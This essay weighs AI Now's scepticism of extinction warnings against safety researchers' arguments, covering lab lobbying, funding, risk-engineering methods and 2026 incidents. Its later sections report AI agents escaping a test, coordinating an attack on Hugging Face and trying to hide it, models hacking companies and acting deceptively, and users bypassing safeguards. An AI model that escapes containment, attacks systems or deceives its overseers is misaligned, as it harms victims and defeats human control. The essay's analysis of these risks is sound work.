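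A lighter bill, SB 53, became law a year later. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and Anthropic endorsed it before Newsom signed it. According to Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, Amodei prefers to begin with transparency because it would give legislators evidence for stronger rules later, while detailed rules written too early might be useless. Transformer replies that this is far too slow for someone who expects extremely powerful AI within a year or two. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that the technology industry fiercely opposed New York's RAISE Act, even though it was also a transparency bill.

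The labs have supported regulation in general and then resisted or softened many binding rules, as AI Now would have predicted. There is much less evidence of the licensing strategy. Altman proposed licences in 2023, but no lab has since put comparable effort into getting them. Yet opponents of regulation prefer the licensing version of the argument. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture," meaning that Anthropic uses fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Sacks concludes that the government should regulate less, whereas AI Now wants stronger laws and action against monopolies. The accusation can also serve the interests of investors in companies that would rather have no rules.

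### The money behind the safety movement

Companies that warn about extinction have an obvious interest in the matter, but many of the people who give such warnings work for charities, so it also matters who funds those charities. The most important funder has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Its published grants include $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was a non-profit, and more than $5 million to the Center for AI Safety in 2022. The Future of Life Institute received its largest gift, cryptocurrency worth about $665 million at the time, from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network.

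Some donors have also owned part of a lab. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both Skype and the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz invested in it too. People also moved between these organisations, and Nolan writes that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. AI Now refuses corporate donations, but that rule would not prevent this kind of conflict, because a charity that takes no money from companies can still depend on a donor who owns shares in Anthropic.

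These ties might explain why parts of the movement trusted Anthropic for so long, but not the belief in extinction risk, which Tallinn and others held before Anthropic existed. The ties also did not prevent open conflict in the autumn of 2026.

### Replies, and a statement against Anthropic

Safety researchers can reply that a claim may serve someone's interests and still be true. Smoke alarm companies profit from the fear of fire, for example, but fire is a real danger. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses extinction risk because the labs talk about it, though it doesn't refute the claim that the leading companies benefit from such talk. Deciding whether the danger is real requires examining the evidence, and the motives of the people describing it are only a reason to check more carefully.

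Many people who warn of extinction also have no obvious stake in a lab. Hinton gave up a job at Google before speaking out, and Bengio is a university professor. Prestige and research grants can influence academics too, but neither man depends on OpenAI's public reputation. Some of the labs' harshest critics used to work for them. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told *Fortune* that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed."

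The Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 extinction statement Amodei had signed, publicly turned against his company, Anthropic, on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first," and that it is "not a safe AI company." The signatories accuse Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while lobbying for "self-serving regulation." *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center's announcement also said Anthropic had lobbied to weaken safety bills and was presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage.

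An Anthropic spokesperson told *Fortune* that the company was trying to start "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can also succeed commercially. The argument has merit, because a lab that falls behind cannot set standards for others. But outsiders find it hard to check, because almost any commercial success can count as a contribution to safety.

The statement is strong evidence against the idea that the safety movement works for the labs. But it also repeats much of the claim that extinction talk serves the leading companies. Hendrycks and his co-signatories now say of one company, Anthropic, roughly what Khlaaf said in February, that talk of safety helped to sell it. They still disagree with her about the danger. The Center for AI Safety thinks that Anthropic's warnings are correct and its conduct contradicts them, whereas Khlaaf objects to the priority given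 to catastrophe. The signatories included Tegmark and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, but also Émile Torres, a prominent opponent of the movement's philosophy.

### Fighting for state laws

AI Now and the safety groups had already been on the same side in 2025. That May, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Kak testified against the ban before a House subcommittee, and the Future of Life Institute also opposed it. AI Now wanted states to be able to act on discrimination, surveillance and working conditions, while safety groups were hoping for laws like SB 53. The ban would have blocked both kinds of law, with no comprehensive federal law to replace them. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

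The labs took different positions. In March, OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state rules in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, and had stressed competition with China. Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year ban as too blunt. The main argument for the ban concerned American competitiveness, which AI Now had identified in 2023 as a source of corporate power. Fear of extinction mostly counted against the ban.

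Supporters of the ban tried again that autumn. Michael Kleinman, head of US policy at the Future of Life Institute, calls such an exemption for the AI industry "corporate welfare" in the *FLI Newsletter November 2025* (2025), a phrase AI Now could have used. President Trump then issued an executive order that relies on federal funding and enforcement to counter state AI laws, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67*.

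In October 2026, a draft federal bill written by Anthropic leaked. It too would have overridden state laws. The Future of Life Institute says experts overwhelmingly criticised the bill for weakening the states' efforts and protecting too little against catastrophe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was more sympathetic. He found the bill stronger in some respects and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, the proposal on which Anthropic had based it. But it would have overridden so much state law that he could not say it was clearly better than passing nothing.

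## The extinction warnings of September 2026 and the dispute over evidence

The month before Anthropic's draft bill leaked, some of the company's researchers publicly warned that AI might kill everyone. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) traces the new wave of warnings to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Coxon had also worked at OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), then put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, objects that nobody has supported such claims in the way her profession would require.

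### From a resignation to a call for slower development

Little in Coxon's warning was new. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counts at least four similar resignations or mass statements at the leading labs since 2023. But Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, while Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February warning that "the world is in peril," drew about 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg thinks timing explains much of the difference, because by September large majorities of Americans opposed having a data centre built near them. He also mentions the "availability cascade," Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible the more often people hear it. Since a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether the warning was right.

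The endorsements from specialists deserve more weight. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate." Paul Christiano had long expected AI to advance gradually and safely, but he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent seemed "a not unreasonable estimate."

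Pressure for a slowdown had been building since July, when OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped from a test and attacked another company. Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier." Fortune (2026) reported that they asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and said that developers should slow down now. In *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Wheatley (2026) explains that Amodei wanted more time between major advances, not a halt, so that developers could evaluate each model properly. He also proposed giving independent evaluators the same access as employees. Musk agreed within hours, and Altman said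 OpenAI would also admit such evaluators.

Some columnists doubted the executives' sincerity. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called the warnings highly convenient for the executives. Khlaaf's objection would hold even if all of them were sincere.

### AI Now's answer

That autumn, AI Now's staff often talked about what companies were already doing. The institute's *Press* page lists Sarah Myers West's appearance on C-SPAN television on 8 October to discuss how governments should regulate AI, and two *New York Times* pieces of 26 October. In one, Kate Brennan, a senior director at the institute, shifted a discussion of AI rules from abstract risk to companies "willing to gamble with our lives and our economy," in the institute's summary. The phrase is close to Coxon's, but adds the economy. In the other, the research scientist Boyan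 Milanov blamed AI companies for failing to apply standard cybersecurity protocols.

On 19 October the institute and the media organisation More Perfect Union held the People's AI Assembly in New York. Mayor Zohran Mamdani argued that AI's rapid spread was not inevitable and that public officials should hold the companies accountable. The crowd cheered Lina Khan, former head of the Federal Trade Commission. Mamdani backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centres, which would also slow the industry, but for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as electricity bills and local control.

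Khlaaf discussed the extinction claims in *WIRED* on 10 November, as she had with CNN and the *Guardian* in September. According to the AI Now Institute, she distinguished real concerns about AI safety from unsubstantiated claims about extinction, and pointed to the existing field of risk assessment, which has rigorous standards and methods.

### How safety engineers assess a danger

Engineers in that field first define a system and its use. A hospital pump that delivers a painkiller, for example, has known users, drugs and dose ranges. They list the hazards, such as an overdose, and trace each to its possible causes, which might include a software fault, a worn sensor or a nurse pressing the wrong key. They then estimate how likely each hazard is and how much harm it would do.

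Suppose the pump's software orders a dangerous dose once in 10,000 uses, and a separate alarm misses such a dose once in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a patient receives an undetected overdose about once in 10 million uses. If a single power fault can disable both the software and the alarm, undetected overdoses could be far more common. Engineers therefore spend much of their effort looking for shared causes.

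Finally, they compare the estimate with a threshold that the manufacturer does not choose. Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe, for instance, want any failure that would destroy an airliner to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. If the manufacturer cannot show this, the aircraft does not carry passengers. The estimates are then corrected in light of experience. In a 404 Media article that the AI Now Institute excerpts, Guerra, a specialist who like Khlaaf supports nuclear energy, said it is safe "because we make it safe," through licensing and studying what went wrong.

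### What the forecasts leave out

Hubinger's estimate has almost none of these parts. It covers any AI built in the next ten years, for any purpose, and he presented it as his personal view. An engineer would want to know which failures must occur before everyone dies, in what order, and how likely each one is. Without those steps, other experts can agree or disagree with the total but cannot locate any mistake in it.

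Hinton's numbers have a similar problem. Lichtenberg writes that Hinton put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent in 2023. His 10 percent in 2026 was for human extinction, a narrower event, so comparing the two figures does not establish whether three years of rapid progress made him more worried.

Khlaaf has also questioned how artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined. When Google DeepMind published a 145-page paper on AGI safety in April 2025, she told TechCrunch that the concept was too ill-defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically," according to the AI Now Institute. Although companies can test a particular model in a particular job, they cannot measure the failure rate of AGI when each company defines it differently.

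Khlaaf is just as strict about warnings that concern existing models. In 2025 Anthropic described a filter meant to stop its model Claude from helping anyone build a nuclear weapon. She called this security theatre, arguing that a model is only as good as its training data and that the filter had nothing to protect if Claude had never seen nuclear secrets. In April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public and described the software vulnerabilities the model had found, she said the company had left out key details needed to check its claims. Evaluators with the access Amodei now promises could check such details, although companies would still be granting that access voluntarily.

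Some researchers who study catastrophic risk accept part of the criticism. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) says that discussion of AI's risks often lacks "concrete causal pathways mapping hazard to harm." It sets out step-by-step pathways for six kinds of catastrophe, including a sudden and a gradual loss of control. These pathways supply the part of a safety analysis that is missing from Hubinger's number, but they only describe how a disaster could happen, and someone would still have to estimate the likelihood of each step.

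### Who sets the threshold

Khlaaf thinks the labs have also changed what people mean by safety. In an April 2025 AI Now report on the national security risks of weakened AI safety frameworks, she and Myers West argue that the labs and some safety organisations have replaced established methods with vaguer ones of their own. They say talk of existential risk and an arms race then makes it easier to justify using AI in the military at a level of risk that engineers would normally reject. In an earlier paper with Meredith Whittaker, they gave the example of the debate about military AI, which had focused on whether models might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and underappreciated the risks that commercial models already in military use posed to civilians.

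Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which the company loosened in February 2026, shows what can happen when a company sets its own threshold. Myers West told the radio programme Marketplace that Anthropic had originally promised that if it believed its tools had become too capable for it to control, it "would stop building them." Anthropic could relax this limit because it had written the limit and judged its own compliance. An aircraft maker has no such freedom to relax a limit on fatal failures when a competitor is about to launch a new plane. People who take extinction seriously have at least as much reason as AI Now to object to this.

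### A danger with no accident record

Safety researchers answer that nobody can count past extinctions, so a method that relies on past failures will always find too little evidence until it is too late. This reply is strong against anyone who wants statistics but weaker against Khlaaf, because engineers have often analysed disasters that had not yet happened. American regulators published a detailed study of reactor accidents in 1975, four years before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They had no record of large accidents at commercial plants, so they worked out sequences of smaller failures and estimated how often each part might break.

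Standard engineering methods for estimating risk are harder to apply to AI. Unlike a valve, an AI agent pursuing a goal may try one route after another until it finds a gap. Several safeguards that seem independent can then fail for the same reason, and multiplying their failure rates makes the system look safer than it is. Safety researchers can therefore say that these methods would understate the danger if engineers applied them to AI without changes. That does not make a personal estimate accurate, and better methods would have to come from experiments on how often agents get past particular safeguards.

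The size of the estimate also matters. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Spread evenly over a decade, 10 percent is about 1 percent a year. American nuclear regulators use one in 10,000 a year as a benchmark for severe damage to a reactor's core, an accident that may kill nobody. Even if Hubinger's estimate were a hundred times too high, the yearly risk of extinction would still be about equal to that benchmark for a single reactor. Khlaaf could reply that an estimate with no method behind it might be wrong by a factor of a million.

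The dispute then depends on who bears the burden of proof. In ordinary safety engineering, the maker has to show that a product is safe, and a lack of evidence of danger is not enough. Kak and Myers West wanted AI companies to bear the same burden in 2023. If regulators applied it to the most advanced models, the lack of good evidence about extinction would count against releasing them. Khlaaf's standard is therefore a good reason to distrust Hubinger's number, but it does not justify a government ignoring the possibility of extinction.

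Governments still have to decide which risks to address first. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, which draws on a review of 383 papers on AI safety, recommends starting with risks that people can already measure while keeping unlikely catastrophes in view. Misuse is one of many such measurable risks. Two days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic reported that people had repeatedly bypassed its safeguards for purposes such as cyberattacks and mass surveillance, as Millar (2026) recounts in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*. A regulator can count such cases and check whether a new safeguard reduces them.

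### Whether someone could switch it off

Whittaker's doubts about an AI takeover are less technical than Khlaaf's. In her May 2023 interview with Fast Company, she said there was no evidence that large models had "the spark of consciousness." She thought people fall into a kind of trance when a machine seems to listen to them, and start to believe that someone is there. She also pointed out that AI depends on servers that people can unplug and data centres that can flood or run out of cooling water.

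Whittaker's remark about consciousness rebuts the inference that a chatbot is dangerous because it talks as if it were alive. It does not settle the dispute over existential risk, because the usual argument for that risk does not require AI to be conscious.

Whittaker's point about servers is better. An agent that runs only on its maker's computers stops when the maker turns them off. But someone has to notice the problem first, and Google disclosed only in September 2026 that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May. Amodei fears that AI could soon spread "persistent bots" across the internet, where no single owner could turn them off. The owner must also be willing to act, and a company would lose money by shutting down a profitable system. Whittaker's own view of corporate power therefore gives a reason to worry that a company would not shut down a harmful system, whether or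 not the system is conscious.

### Negligence or loss of control

The incidents of 2026 gave both sides real cases to argue about instead of hypothetical ones. In the July case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Outside investigators found that some 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and then tried to cover it up, according to Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026). Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had also broken into other companies' systems. In September OpenAI published six more cases of models acting deceptively (Slashdot, *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively*, 2026). The company said it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep advancing "at maximum speed for much longer."

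Futrelle argues in *The Nation* that its readers should now be afraid and demand aggressive regulation. The magazine is left-wing, and its readers might be expected to share AI Now's suspicion of the industry. He compares the incidents to cockroaches, since someone who sees one in a kitchen can assume there are more. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, who felt that the Hugging Face attack was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." Cotra feared that future agents would hide their tracks better and that there might not be another warning as clear.

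The comparison with cockroaches supports the claim that more incidents have occurred than the public knows about. It is weaker evidence of an extinction risk, because even a hundred undiscovered hacks would only be evidence of hacking. Cotra's percentage is also hard to interpret, since nobody has measured the distance to a takeover. Futrelle himself notes that the agents did not show superhuman intelligence. They did show persistence and coordination against a target that nobody had told them to attack. Safety researchers had predicted this behavior, and older software does not exhibit it.

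AI Now's reading, as Milanov put it, begins with the companies' failure to take standard precautions. Sam (2026), in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, presents the alternatives as incompetent security or models about to escape their developers' control, but both can be true of the same event. A better-secured test might have contained the agents, and in that sense OpenAI was negligent. But the agents also tried to get out, and a stronger barrier would have hidden that attempt without explaining why they made it.

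Future incidents could show which problem is more serious. Milanov's explanation will look sufficient if ordinary security keeps stopping agents as they become more capable, but not if agents keep escaping from environments that independent experts had judged secure. For now, either carelessness across the industry or a shared property of the models could explain why several companies had similar incidents. Responsibility is easier to settle, because a company that gives an agent access to the internet is answerable for what the agent does there, even if it did not foresee the result.

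### Products that work better than they did

AI Now's scepticism in 2023 also rested on the claim that AI products often fail to do what their makers promise. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is one way to test this. Assessors judge whether AI agents' work on real freelance projects that clients had paid for is at least as good as a human professional's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects, which was consistent with the sceptics' claim. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

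After a rise that large in thirteen months, it is no longer reasonable to treat AI's abilities as mostly marketing. The result also weakens one common reason for dismissing the risk of extinction, that the systems are too weak to do much harm. It does not show how a capable agent would cause human extinction, and most of Khlaaf's case against the forecasts concerns those missing steps.

The same result leaves Khlaaf's worries about present uses largely intact. An agent that falls short on almost six projects in ten may still be worth paying for, because a client can reject bad work. A pilot or a hospital often can't reject a bad output. In March 2026, after reports that the US military was using AI to help plan air attacks on Iran, Khlaaf told NBC News that the promised speed was a cover for "indiscriminate targeting," given how inaccurate the models are. Better models will make fewer errors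 per decision, but armies and hospitals will respond by handing them more decisions, so the total harm could rise even as the error rate falls.
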